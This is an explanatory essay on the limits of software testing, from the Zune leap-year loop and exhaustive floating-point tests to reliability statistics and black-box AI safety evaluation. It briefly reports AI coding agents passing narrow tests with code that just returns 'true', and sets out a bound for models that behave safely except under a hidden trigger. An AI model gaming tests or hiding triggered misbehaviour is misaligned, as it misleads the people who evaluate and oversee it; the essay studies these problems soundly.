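# Testing and Understanding: Whether Tests Can Rule Out Failures in Complex and Self-Modifying Software

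## What the argument says and where it comes from

Software testing means running a program on chosen inputs and checking whether the results are right. Developers release most software on the basis of such tests. But a test shows only how the program handles the case that was run, and any sizable program can encounter far more cases than anyone will test. Since the 1960s, computer scientists have disagreed about how much people need to understand a program's inner workings to make up for the untested cases. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) later took up the question and added the worry that an AI system might rewrite the code its makers had tested.

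Microsoft's portable music player, the Zune, contained a small example. It stored the date as a number of days, counting 1 January 1980 as day 1, and a short loop turned that number into a year and a day of the year. In outline:

```
start with year = 1980
as long as days is more than 365:
    if year is a leap year:
        if days is more than 366:
            take 366 from days and move to the next year
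    otherwise:
        take 365 from days and move to the next year
```

Day 741, for instance, is 10 January 1982. The loop subtracts 366 days for 1980 and 365 for 1981, then correctly stops at 1982 with 10 days left. On 31 December 2008, the loop reached 2008 with 366 days left. It could not stop because 366 is more than 365, but it subtracted nothing because 366 is not more than 366, so it repeated forever. According to *hello w0rld0*, a Microsoft developer's blog, the player ran this code whenever it started up, so the whole device froze. *Surviving Z2K* (Los Angeles Times, 2009) reported that an estimated 1 million players froze. They worked again the next day.

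The loop gives the right answer on every date except the last day of a leap year, which is one day in 1,461. A tester who tried a hundred random dates would have had about a 93% chance of missing the mistake, and one who tried a thousand would still have missed it about half the time. Microsoft's quality control missed it too, although *Debugging the Zune Blackout*, a walkthrough of the code from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, rated that quality control as pretty good by industry standards.

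### Terms

A *test* is one run of a program on a chosen case, with a judgement of whether the result is right. SWEBOK's *Software Testing*, a chapter in the software engineering profession's guide to its field, defines testing as using a finite set of cases selected from a domain that is usually infinite. *Exhaustive testing* means testing every case on a stated list of possible cases. For the Zune loop, the list might be every date from 1980 to 2040. Testing them all would take about 22,000 runs, and the loop would have hung on the 366th.

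*Coverage* is the share of some countable feature of a program that a set of tests exercises. The feature may be lines of code, branches (the ways each decision in the code can go) or combinations of settings. A single test of the Zune loop, using the date 10 January 1982, runs every line and passes. Hanselman's *Back to Basics* uses this bug to warn programmers against reading much into full line coverage. Full branch coverage would also have required a test in which a leap year has no more than 366 days left, and inside this loop only the date that triggers the bug meets that condition.

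A *specification* states what a program should do. The Zune code, for example, should return the correct year and day for any count of days. A *test oracle* is whatever decides whether a test's result is correct. A printed calendar would serve for the Zune, but many programs have no such convenient reference. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, treats the difficulty of telling right output from wrong as a research problem of its own. Oracles can also be wrong, so the reliability of a passed test depends on the oracle used. In *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, Kaner distinguishes a miss, where the tester passes a program that did something wrong, from a false alarm, where the tester fails a program that behaved properly.

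A *fault* is a mistake in a program's design or code. A *failure* is an occasion on which the program does something it should not, usually because of a fault. The distinction matters because a fault can exist for years before it causes a failure. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues) calls a fault dormant until it produces an error in the system's state, and active when it does. It also counts it as a failure when a system follows its specification but the specification was inadequate. The *trigger* is the condition on inputs or internal state under which a fault produces a failure. An *operational profile* describes how often each kind of input occurs in real use. The Zune's profile was unusual because every player received the same date on the same day, so a trigger that occurs once every four years affected all of them at once.

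*Black-box* methods judge a program only by its inputs and outputs, while *white-box* methods use its internal structure. *Understanding* is an account of how a program works that lets a person predict its behaviour in untested cases. Once Princeton CITP had traced the loop, it could predict, without testing one, that an unpatched Zune would next freeze on 31 December 2012. *Formal verification* is a mathematical proof, usually machine-checked, that a model of a program meets its specification. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes an arrangement in which a person or a machine writes the proof in a formal language and a small, trusted program checks that each step follows from the rules of logic.

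A *self-modifying system* changes the code, weights or procedures which produce its own later behaviour. (Weights are the numbers inside a trained neural network that determine what it computes.)

### The five premises

The argument against relying on tests alone rests on five premises:

1. Tests observe a finite number of runs.
2. The possible runs of complex software vastly outnumber the runs that anyone tests.
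3. Some failures have triggers too rare or too particular for the tests to hit.
4. Knowledge of the internal structure can settle untested cases.
5. A system that modifies itself is no longer the system that its makers tested.

Premises 1 to 3 imply that complex software can pass its tests and still contain undetected failures. Premise 1 is hard to dispute. Premise 2 depends on the number of possible cases, which varies by program; a modern computer could easily test all 22,000 dates in the Zune loop. The argument depends mostly on premise 3. If every fault caused failures across a broad range of inputs, a modest sample would expose them all, however many cases remained untested. A large number of untested cases therefore does not by itself prove that any of them would fail.

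Premise 4 offers a remedy. Someone could accept all the earlier premises but reject this one for a particular system because they think nobody can understand that system well enough. They would then have a reason for distrust but no better method to recommend. Premise 5 is about the age of the evidence, since even thorough tests examined an earlier version of the system. How much that matters depends on what changed. A system that rewrites one display routine has not obviously lost the benefit of all its earlier tests.

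### From Dijkstra's black box to Yudkowsky's chip

The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra gave the classic statement of the first four premises in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970). He began with a hardware example, a multiplying circuit whose possible inputs would take more than 10,000 years to try. An engineer who treats such a circuit as a black box can test only a sample of the inputs, which may miss whole classes of critical cases. The same is true of programs, and Dijkstra drew the conclusion, which programmers still repeat, that testing can show that bugs are present but never that they are absent.

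The problem gets worse as programs grow. If a program has N components and each is correct with probability p, the whole program is correct with probability of roughly p^N. With a thousand components, that is about 1 in 23,000 if each is 99% likely to be correct, and still only 37% if each is 99.9% likely. The formula assumes that mistakes in different components are independent, but adding components that might be wrong lowers the chance even without that assumption. Confidence in a large program therefore requires near-certainty about each component, which sampling is least able to provide.

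Dijkstra's lecture *On the reliability of programs* concluded that "we cannot afford to regard the mechanism as a black box". An engineer who studies the structure can argue that if certain cases work, all the others must too, and this reasoning replaces most of the tests. Dijkstra knew that for an arbitrary program the reasoning often becomes unmanageable and leaves bugs undetected. He therefore proposed that programmers write only "intellectually manageable programs", whose structure keeps the arguments short, and he saw no reason why the number of necessary tests should not fall to zero. He was more cautious about practice in the *Notes*. After proving at tiresome length that a simple loop, about the size of the Zune's date loop, was correct, he said that he would not dare, at least for the present, to make such proofs a programmer's duty.

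Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, applied the argument to machines that rewrite themselves. In a draft chapter on AI and global risk, Yudkowsky (2006) pointed out that no general method can predict whether an arbitrary program computes even simple multiplication. Engineers can still build chips that multiply reliably because they choose designs they understand. He then addressed the common objection that a sufficiently powerful AI would modify its own code and so break any constraint its makers had imposed. He first replied that being able to change one's goals is not a motive for changing them, and gave the example that he would not knowingly take a pill that made him enjoy murder. The remaining danger is that a rewrite could change the system's goals by accident.

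Yudkowsky used the example of a chip with 155 million transistors, which cannot be patched once customers have it, so engineers prove the design valid. A person chooses each intermediate result, a complex theorem-proving program generates a formal proof of it, and a simple verifier checks every step. The verifier makes a proof of ten billion steps as trustworthy as a proof of ten, whereas a human reader would overlook something. In 2006 this division of labour was unavoidable, because theorem provers working alone faced exponentially many possibilities, and human mathematicians could find their way through them but made errors. Yudkowsky suggested that an advanced AI might combine the two abilities and prove each change to its own code valid before making it. He offered this as one way such a system might keep its goals stable through many rewrites, but did not work out the details.

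Theorem-proving tools have advanced since 2006. Lean (2026), the project behind a widely used proof language, reported that the computer scientist Ilya Sergey had verified a safety-checking component of the programming language Move in 39,000 lines of machine-checked mathematics. The AI model Claude repaired broken proofs and handled the routine cases, but new proof strategies still needed human insight. However, Sergey verified ordinary software with a precise specification, not an AI system's own goals.

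By 2013 the contrast between black-box tests and inspection had become familiar in writing about AI safety. Luke Muehlhauser, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute), summarised it in MIRI's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*. On this view, tests from the outside give engineers some grounds for trusting a system, and inspection allows further kinds of checking, but many of the most capable methods are among the hardest to inspect. Muehlhauser placed methods on a spectrum of transparency. Systems that store their knowledge as explicit logical statements are towards the transparent end, because an engineer can examine each statement and sometimes prove properties of the whole system. Neural networks are near the opaque end, because their behaviour depends on a great many numbers that mean little to a reader. He traced the concern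 back at least to Margaret Boden, who in 1977 asked for programs explicit enough that people could see what they were doing.

Muehlhauser called this "one common view" rather than a consensus. He doubted that the ranking holds for larger systems. A logical system of 200 rules may be clearer than a probabilistic network of 200 nodes, but nobody had shown that the same is true at 100,000. He also asked how much transparency depends on the system itself and how much on the tools for inspecting it. That question matters for premise 4, because if better tools can make an opaque system readable, opacity depends partly on the state of research.

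### The case for judging by behaviour

Opponents of the argument point out that software harms or helps users only through what it does. They argue that understanding its internals is at best a way to predict its behaviour, and that enough well-chosen tests can justify trust without that understanding. The record gives them a good deal of support, as Tony Hoare, a founder of the mathematical approach to program correctness, conceded in *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?* (1996). He cited an analysis of several thousand deaths linked to dependence on computers, of which software errors explained only ten or so. Telephone exchanges ran on tens of millions of lines of code and received thousands of updates a year, almost none of it proved correct.

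Hoare's explanation was that a test checks the methods that produced a program as much as the program itself. If engineers devise severe tests before writing any code, and the finished code passes first time, it is hard to believe that their methods are seriously flawed, and that confidence extends to cases nobody tested. This is a rival to premise 4, because it bases confidence about untested cases on knowledge of how the program was made, while Dijkstra based it on knowledge of the program's structure. Hoare accepted that faults remain. He compared them to two kinds of mosquito, a vicious kind that bites at once and gets swatted, and a far more numerous kind that hardly ever bites and that people can live with comfortably.

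A failure that almost never happens by chance may happen once an attacker finds its trigger, so its rarity is reassuring only while nobody is looking for it. In *Retrospective* (2009), Hoare wrote that setting proof against testing had been his "basic mistake", since each supplies evidence the other lacks, but he also observed that hackers exploit weaknesses that no reasonable test strategy could remove. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro extended the point to hostile AI in *Provably safe systems* (2023), arguing that where no proof of safety exists, such systems would very likely find and exploit the vulnerabilities.

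John Goodenough and Susan Gerhart proved in *Toward a theory of test data selection* (1975) that properly structured tests can demonstrate the absence of errors, which refutes Dijkstra's "never" as a universal claim. The theorem requires the tests to be reliable in a defined sense, and running every statement, or even every path through the code, is usually not enough to meet that definition. The tester needs a further argument about the program to show that the tests are reliable before a passing result can count as proof.

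The boldest current version of the behavioural view comes from the software company StrongDM. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) sets out two of its rules, that humans must not write the code and must not review it. AI agents write it, and StrongDM's *Techniques* describes the result as opaque, with its correctness inferred only from externally visible behaviour. In the company's first attempts, agents found that code which simply returned "true" would pass a narrowly written test. McCarthy's team responded by improving the behavioural evidence, still without reading the code. They kept scenarios, which describe what users need to accomplish, outside the code the agents work on, built working imitations of outside services such as Slack and Google Docs, and ran thousands of scenarios an hour. This makes cheating harder and the sample much larger, but it does not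 remove premise 3, because the scenarios still come from people's and models' ideas of what might go wrong. Writing about StrongDM's method, the programmer Willison (2026) called how to prove that such software works perhaps the most consequential question in software development.

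## When every case can be tested, and what that proves

Some programs have so few possible cases that a computer can try them all, but even multiplication can have too many. In *On the reliability of programs*, Dijkstra described a machine at his university that multiplied 27-bit numbers, a bit being a single 0 or 1. There are 2^27 such numbers, about 134 million, and so 2^54 pairs to multiply. At the machine's speed of 2^14 multiplications a second, trying every pair would take 2^40 seconds, which Dijkstra put at 30,000 years.

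At 10^12 multiplications a second, the same test takes about five hours. But modern processors multiply 64-bit numbers, and testing all 2^128 pairs at that speed would take about 10^19 years, several hundred million times the age of the universe. Each extra bit of length quadruples the number of pairs, so doubling a computer's speed does not make up for even one more bit.

Dijkstra argued that the circuit must be able to multiply any pair of numbers correctly, even though his machine would perform only a negligible fraction of these multiplications in its lifetime. He called the view that only those few need to be right simple-minded. Programmers write "a times b" without knowing what values a and b will have. If they couldn't rely on the circuit for every pair, they would have to work out which numbers might turn up in each program and check those pairs separately.

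### Testing every 32-bit number

A function that takes one 32-bit number can easily be tested on every possible input. Computers usually store fractions and very large or small quantities as floating-point numbers, a binary version of scientific notation with a fixed number of digits. *Accuracy of Mathematical Functions in Julia* (Mikaitis and Rizyal, 2025) lists how many finite values each standard format has. The times below assume a million tests a second.

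| Input | Number of cases | Time to test them all |
|---|---|---|
| One 16-bit number | 63,488 | 0.06 seconds |
| Two 16-bit numbers | about 4.0 × 10^9 | 67 minutes |
| One 32-bit number | 4,278,190,080 | 71 minutes |
| Two 32-bit numbers | about 1.8 × 10^19 | about 580,000 years |
| One 64-bit number | about 1.8 × 10^19 | about 580,000 years |

*Accuracy of Mathematical Functions in Single Precision* (Zimmermann, 2020) reports tests of 30 functions from the GNU C library, which many Linux programs use to compute sines, logarithms and other functions. Zimmermann ran each function on every finite 32-bit value and compared the results with those of MPFR, a slower library that guarantees the 32-bit number nearest to the true value. The square root function always returned the nearest number. The function for powers of ten failed to do so for exactly one input, −10.43461704. A million random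 tests would have had about a 1 in 4,300 chance of including that input.

This is a clear case of premise 3, though the answer was off by only one unit in its last binary digit. The same tests found much larger errors in j0, a function used in the physics of waves. But j0 missed the best answer for nearly a third of all inputs, so a few random tests would have exposed the problem, and the library's developers already knew about it.

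Small differences in rounding can still matter. In *Accuracy of Mathematical Functions in Single, Double, Double Extended, and Quadruple Precision*, Gladman, Innocente and colleagues (2025) mention that differing results between libraries can have consequences such as missed collisions at the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator. They repeated the exhaustive tests on 13 libraries. By then the GNU library had adopted code from a project devoted to correct rounding, and 30 of its functions gave the best answer for every 32-bit input. Zimmermann (2026) reported further gains that August in *Accuracy of Mathematical Functions*.

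For functions of two 32-bit numbers, such as x to the power y, Gladman and colleagues had to search selectively. Their program splits the range of inputs in half, tries random values in each half and searches more closely where it finds the largest error. This gives the largest error found so far, but a larger one may exist.

They also considered 64-bit inputs out of reach, but Lefèvre, Ly and Zimmermann, in *Computing hard-to-round cases of sin, cos, tan in double precision*, found a way to search them. They looked for inputs whose exact sine is so close to the dividing line between two possible answers that a slight inaccuracy could make a library return the wrong one. Checking one input with MPFR takes roughly 10,000 processor cycles, far too many for a search of this size. So they sorted the inputs into sequences along which the sine changes very slowly, and approximated it in each sequence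 with a cubic polynomial. Moving to the next input then took three additions. They proved that this method could not skip a hard input. The search for sine took less than two weeks on up to 16 computers, or nearly four trillion inputs a second or more.

The search produced about a million hard inputs for sine, and any library can now be tested on them in moments. Libmcr, an older library advertised as rounding correctly, failed on 314 of them. An earlier search over smaller numbers had missed three hard inputs because Zimmermann had used the search program wrongly. Toru Koizumi found those three, and Lefèvre and colleagues checked that their new method finds them too. Besides faster computers, the new search needed a mathematical argument about how sines behave and a check that people had carried it out properly.

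### Memory, order and long inputs

A sine function has no memory, so the same input should always give the same answer, but most software's response also depends on what has happened before. Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis explain in *Model Checking* that if n components run side by side and each can be in any of m states, the whole system may have m^n states. Memory follows the same rule, with two states for each bit. One kilobyte has 8,192 bits and therefore 2^8192 possible contents, a number with 2,467 digits. A real program will never reach most of these, but finding out which ones it can reach requires analysing the program.

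The order of events adds more cases. If two programs share some memory and each takes ten steps, their steps can interleave in 184,756 ways. Three such programs can interleave in about 5.5 trillion ways. The operating system usually chooses the order, so a tester who runs the same test twice may be testing two different cases without knowing it.

Good design can limit some of this growth. Dijkstra considered a group of programs running in parallel, with M operations that might disturb something all the programs rely on. If the operations can overlap in time, someone checking the design has to consider up to 2^M − 1 combinations. Forcing the operations to take turns reduces this to M cases, so 20 operations require 20 cases instead of up to 1,048,575.

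Long inputs also multiply the cases. A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would have 100,000^20, or 10^100, possible prompts of 20 tokens, roughly the length of one sentence. Nearly all are gibberish, but even if only one in 10^50 made sense, 10^50 sensible prompts would remain. Testing them at 10^12 prompts a second would take about 3 × 10^30 years.

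### What a complete pass proves

Passing a test of every possible input does not prove that a program is correct. The computer scientist John Regehr gives a small example in *Exhaustive Testing is Not a Proof of Correctness*. He wrote a function in the programming language C that was supposed to return whatever number it received, for whole numbers from −5 to 5. The function's body was empty, so nothing in it told the computer to return anything. He compiled the program (translated it into machine instructions) and ran it on all eleven numbers. Every answer was right, most likely because the number was still in the place where the rest of the program looked for the result.

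Regehr then recompiled the program with optimisation on, a setting that makes the compiler produce faster code. The function returned 1,322,972,520 for −5, 26 for −4, and 17 or 18 for every other input. Passing all eleven tests had not shown that the C program was correct.

Passing every test doesn't prove that the compiled program is correct either, although Regehr inspected the machine code of the first version and found that it was. A compiled program can pass every test by relying on a fault in the operating system or the processor, such as the division fault in Intel's Pentium chip, and then fail elsewhere. To prove the whole computer correct, hardware included, Regehr would have had to try every input in every state that the hardware and operating system could be in, and even then a stray particle could flip a bit. He concluded that tests on a physical machine give only probable guarantees,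 while a proof concerns a mathematical object. He suggested turning such tests into a proof by using a formal semantics, a mathematical definition of what each instruction does, to work out the program's result for every input.

A commenter on the post objected that enumerating every case is a valid method of proof if the semantics match the system the tester ran and the checks in the tests match the specification. On this view, Regehr's tests failed as a proof of the C program because they examined one compiled version of it, but they could have served as a proof about that version's machine code. The commenter advised being especially careful to note exactly what one has proved.

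The two positions are close because Regehr's proposal is itself a proof by enumeration. They differ over how much the first condition leaves undone. Running the program more often cannot show that a mathematical description matches a real processor, so that part of the argument must come from knowledge of the processor.

The example also shows that a test is exhaustive only relative to a list of cases. Regehr's list had eleven inputs and left out the compiler setting. In their survey of test oracles, Barr and colleagues define a test's stimuli to include anything that can change the program's observable behaviour, such as its configuration, platform and database contents. By that definition, eleven inputs and two compiler settings make at least 22 cases, so eleven runs were not exhaustive.

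The floating-point tests had the same problem. Zimmermann found that the GNU library's exponential function gave different answers for the same input on two Intel processors, with the same compiler and operating system. The library chooses between versions of its code depending on the processor, so a function that passes for every input on one machine may fail on the other. Gladman and colleagues found that AMD's 32-bit hyperbolic tangent function gave the best answer for every input when rounding to the nearest number. Processors can also round towards zero, and in that mode the function returned exactly 1 for an input of about 9.01, when it should have returned the next 32-bit number below 1.

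Testing all four standard rounding modes would take about 17 billion runs instead of 4.3 billion, which is still easy. But the tester has to know that the rounding mode can affect the answer. Black-box tests are a poor way to find this out, because they can't show the effect of a setting the tester never changes. The list of settings to vary has to come from someone who knows what the program depends on.

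### Searching every state of a model

Most people accept some kinds of enumeration as proof, and the commenter's main example was model checking. Clarke and Emerson introduced it in the early 1980s, and Sifakis developed it independently. A model checker works on a mathematical model of a program or circuit, which consists of a finite set of states and the possible moves between them. The specification uses temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic.

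Suppose two programs share a printer and each can be idle, waiting or printing. Together they have nine states. One requirement is that they never print at the same time. The checker starts with both programs idle, follows every possible move and tests whether any path leads to the forbidden state.

Another requirement is that if the first program is waiting, it will eventually print. To test this, the checker works backwards. It marks every state in which the first program is printing, then every state whose possible next moves all lead to marked states, and repeats the second step until it finds no more to mark. If every reachable state in which the first program waits is marked, the requirement holds. If one is unmarked, some sequence of moves keeps the program waiting forever, and most checkers will display it. According to Clarke, some engineers use model checking only to find such sequences.

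The two programs could run forever in infinitely many different orders, but checking nine states is enough to cover them all. The checker avoids the limit in premise 1 by examining states instead of runs, which it can do because someone has given it the system's internal structure. Nobody has to construct a proof by hand, and Emerson called it somewhat surprising that automated search could work so well. He also reported that Dijkstra called model checking "an acceptable crutch".

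The growth in the number of states remains the main obstacle. Emerson wrote that checkers that list states one at a time may be adequate for systems with about a million states. Symbolic model checkers can handle far more because they describe many states at once with a compact formula. For example, the formula "the first bit is 0" covers half of the possible contents of a memory, whatever its size. Engineers also simplify the model by leaving out details they consider inessential. Clarke noted that the growth is unavoidable in the worst case, so these techniques depend on some regularity in the system.

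A checker's result applies to the model. If engineers leave out a detail that matters, the checker can search every state and still miss the failure. Like testers drawing up a list of cases, the engineers need to understand the system well enough to know what they can safely omit.

### Judging the answers

Exhaustive testing makes the test oracle problem more pressing, because nobody can check four billion results by hand and the tester needs an automatic oracle. Zimmermann could use MPFR as one because mathematics defines the correct value of a sine or a square root. Barr and colleagues use the term "ground truth" for an ideal oracle that always gives the right answer, and say that it is available only in the most trivial cases.

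A detailed specification may determine whether every output is correct, but most testers do not have one and must use substitutes. They can compare the program with an earlier version, although the new version may have the same faults. Metamorphic testing checks known relations between answers, such as the rule that the sine of −x is minus the sine of x, but a function that always returned 0 would pass that check. Testers can recognize some failures without a specification, such as crashes, which are almost always wrong. Looking for such failures would have caught the Zune's endless loop, provided that the tester had decided how long to wait before calling the player frozen. Otherwise a person has to judge the output, which is slow and expensive. Even if someone could run all 10^100 short prompts through a language model, they would still need a way to judge 10^100 replies, and many prompts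 have no single correct reply.

An automatic oracle can also have faults. *TestFloat general* explains that TestFloat, a program for testing floating-point arithmetic, compares a computer's answers with those of its own software implementation. Its developer, John Hauser, has warned users that earlier releases of SoftFloat, the companion package that does such arithmetic in software, had bugs in several square root functions. If a processor and its oracle make the same mistake, the tests will not detect it.

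Even with a perfect reference, someone has to decide how much error to allow. According to the GNU C Library's *Errors in Math Functions*, the library's tests report a problem only when a result is off by more than 9 units in the last place. In 2020, the worst errors in its four 32-bit Bessel functions, including j0, were hundreds of millions of units or more. By 2025, Gladman and colleagues measured them at between 8.98 and 9.00 units, so the developers appear to have repaired these functions only enough to pass the tests.

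The specification behind an oracle can also be wrong. The newsletter essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* gives an example. Its author wrote a function that finds the item just before x in a list, and returns the last item if x comes first. The specification required that whenever the answer equals the last item, x must come first. For the list a, r, x, r, the function correctly returns r, but the specification would reject that answer because r is also the last item and x does not come first. The author noticed this only while checking the essay, after the proof tool had failed to verify the code.

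## What a passed sample of tests shows

When nobody can run every case, a tester can run a random sample to estimate how often the program fails. Suppose the program fails on a proportion p of the cases that arise in use, and the tester picks cases at random from that same population. Each test then passes with probability 1 − p, and if the tests are independent, the chance that all n pass is (1 − p)^n. For the Zune loop, where p is 1/1,461, a tester would need about 4,400 random dates for a 95% chance of triggering the bug.

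Usually the tester doesn't know the failure rate p and must estimate it from the test results. Suppose the program passes all n tests without a failure. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so p is about 3/n. A program that fails more often than that would have had less than a 5% chance of passing every test, so statisticians say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n. That bound is 1% after three hundred passed tests and one in a million after three million. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n.

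This rule does not depend on the number of possible inputs. If the sample is random, three thousand clean tests support a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 whether the program has 22,000 possible inputs or 10^100. This considerably weakens premise 2, because a tester can show that failures are uncommon even when a vast number of cases remain untested. The tests cannot rule out failures rarer than 3/n, which are the subject of premise 3.

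The probability that p is below 3/n depends on what else the tester knows, so it need not be 95%. On the Zune, 5,000 random dates would all pass about 3% of the time, and the rule would then put p below 1 in 1,667. Anyone who had read the loop would know that p was higher, at 1 in 1,461.

### Software that must almost never fail

Civil aviation has some of the strictest requirements. Regulators require that no catastrophic failure be expected in the whole working life of all aircraft of one type. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, put that life at 10^8 to 10^9 flights of about 90 minutes each, which means no more than about one failure in 10^9 hours. An aircraft has many systems that must meet this limit. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated that a single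 system that just met it would still have about a 10% chance of failing catastrophically at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

Two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, calculated how long it would take to confirm a failure rate of this kind by testing in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). A flight-control program may receive ten inputs a second, or 360,000 on a ten-hour flight. If it fails on each input with probability p, the probability that it fails at least once in n inputs is 1 − (1 − p)^n. To keep this probability below 10^−9 for the whole flight, p must be below about 2.8 × 10^−15. At that limit, the average time to a failure is about 10^10 hours. Testers would expect to wait 1,141,550 years for the first failure if they ran one copy, or 114 years if they ran 10,000. Such systems are so expensive that testers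 can rarely run more than ten. A single failure also gives only a rough estimate of the rate, so a satisfactory test would take longer still.

However, a short test can cover years of use if a system rarely receives inputs in use and testers can run each one in a tenth of a second. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system with one input a day would need 1.3 years of testing to meet the same requirement, and a system with one input a month would need only 16 days. They doubted that this would help much in practice, since slower systems usually take longer to process each input and someone has to check the answers.

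Computers have since made the exception more important. The emergency shutdown system of a nuclear reactor, for instance, acts only when something else has gone wrong. In 2011, the designers of a proposed British reactor wanted its protection system to fail on no more than one demand in 10^9. By the 3/n rule, showing this takes three billion tests without a failure. If each simulated demand took a tenth of a second, 1,000 computers could run them in three and a half days. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a review of their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accepted that fast computers had made very large simulated tests feasible, but pointed out that the main doubt is then whether the simulation and the test oracle can be trusted. If the simulator leaves out the condition that triggers a fault, even three billion tests will not reveal it.

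Developers normally repair the faults they find, and Butler and Finelli examined whether extrapolating from that improvement could reach the target faster. They used records from six experimental programs. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% as the programmers removed six bugs. Even if the trend continued perfectly, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the flight-control target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

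Littlewood and Strigini explained why progress slows down. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to be found early, so the remaining ones are harder to find and removing them improves the program less. In their example, a command and control system, testers ran the program about 12 times as long, but the average time between failures grew less than fourfold. They also cited data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. This is good evidence for premise 3, at least for software of that kind. It also supports Hoare's view that most of the remaining faults rarely cause failures, although a fault that occurs once every 5,000 years in one copy will occur about once a week across 250,000 copies.

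### Even odds of doing as well again

Littlewood and Strigini also asked what a clean test says about the future, which is usually what a buyer wants to know. Suppose a program has run for t0 hours without failing, and that it fails at some constant but unknown rate λ. Its chance of surviving another t hours would be e^(−λt) if anyone knew λ. An observer who knows nothing about the program can begin by giving every possible rate equal weight. The clean hours then reduce the weight of each rate by a factor of e^(−λt0), so high rates lose most. Averaging the chance of survival over the rates, with their new weights, gives

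t0 / (t0 + t).

When t equals t0, this probability is one half, so after a thousand hours without a failure, the odds of a thousand more are even. The chance of 10,000 more is only 9%, and an observer can be 95% sure of only the next 53 hours without a failure.

Bloomfield and Rushby use this result to explain why nobody can certify an aircraft by testing alone. To have even odds of running another 10^9 hours without failure, a system must first run for 10^9 hours without failure, which takes about 115,000 years. Testing 1,000 copies at once would still take more than a century. Their figure is a tenth of Butler and Finelli's because they allow one failure in 10^9 hours, while Butler and Finelli allowed one in 10^9 ten-hour flights. Statisticians can represent complete ignorance in different ways, but Littlewood and Strigini found that the reasonable methods generally agree to within a factor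 of ten, so switching methods would do little to make the testing time practical.

### Sampling the right cases

All these results assume that the tests resemble real use. If a tester had tried every date from 2005 to 2007 on the Zune, every test would have passed, but the player would still have frozen on the last day of 2008. The sample has to match the operational profile, and Bloomfield and Rushby warn that using a system "randomly" does not achieve this. They add that the test equipment must reproduce the real environment, and that someone must check for effects that build up over time, such as memory filling with old data.

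A profile also describes a particular set of users. Littlewood and Strigini noted that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to use a result from one environment to predict reliability in another. The scenarios that StrongDM's agents run have the same problem. At 5,000 an hour, the company could collect a million runs without a failure in little more than a week, and the 3/n rule would put the failure rate below three in a million. But that bound would apply to customers only if the scenarios were a random sample of what customers do, and running one scenario a thousand times does not produce a thousand independent tests.

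Some researchers have recently tried to give partial credit for tests run under different conditions. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) consider a self-driving car that has driven safely through a winter and will now drive in the same city in summer. In their example, bad conditions make up 14% of winter driving situations and 9% of summer ones, so the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. Even with that confidence, 1,000 failure-free winter situations replace only about 120 summer ones, because the method assumes the worst about everything the assessor has not ruled out. Further winter driving adds less and less to the number of summer situations replaced.

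Passed tests are also stronger evidence when they are independent of one another. Ten thousand video frames from one car journey give a tester much less evidence than ten thousand frames from different journeys, because a camera that handles one frame correctly will probably handle the next. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, found that assessors can sometimes safely ignore this dependence, but that in the worst case even a slight correlation between failures makes their claims dangerously optimistic.

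Poor records cause a similar problem. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that can overrule a self-driving car. The monitor may brake for no reason or fail to brake when it should. If a log lists four failures in 50,000 decisions but not their type, the assessor cannot tell how many were failures to brake. Salako and Muhammad show that claims drawn from such a log may be too optimistic even when the assessor tries to use it cautiously.

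### Rare in the tests, common in use

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculated how badly a mismatch between tests and use can mislead someone who sees only an AI model's outputs. The evaluator runs a random sample of tests and then estimates the model's risk, meaning its average loss in real use. The loss scores each output from 0 for harmless to 1 for the worst possible. In the worst case, the estimate will on average be wrong by at least

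(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m.

Here m is the number of tests, and ε is the chance that a test input contains the trigger for the model's bad behaviour. In real use, that chance is at least δ, which is larger than ε. L is the difference in average loss between inputs with and without the trigger.

The proof compares two models. One is safe, and the other behaves exactly like it except when the trigger is present. All m tests miss the trigger with probability (1 − ε)^m. When they do, the evaluator sees the same results from both models and has to give both the same estimate. Their true risks differ by at least δL, so any shared estimate is wrong by at least δL/2 on average across the two. Srivastava's proof uses a looser argument that establishes only half of that, which explains the 4 in the bound.

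Suppose the trigger appears in one test input in 100,000 but in half of all real inputs, and that the model is harmless without it and does the worst possible thing with it. Then ε is 10^−5, δ is 0.5 and L is 1. After 10,000 tests, (1 − ε)^m is about 0.905, so the error is at least 0.125 × 0.905, or 0.11. The evaluator will probably have seen 10,000 clean results, and so cannot tell a model with no risk from one that misbehaves half the time. After 300,000 tests, which is 3/ε, the bound falls to 0.006. If the trigger were as rare in use as in the tests, the bound after 10,000 tests would be only about two in a million, so the bound of 0.11 is due mostly to the trigger being more common in use than in the tests.

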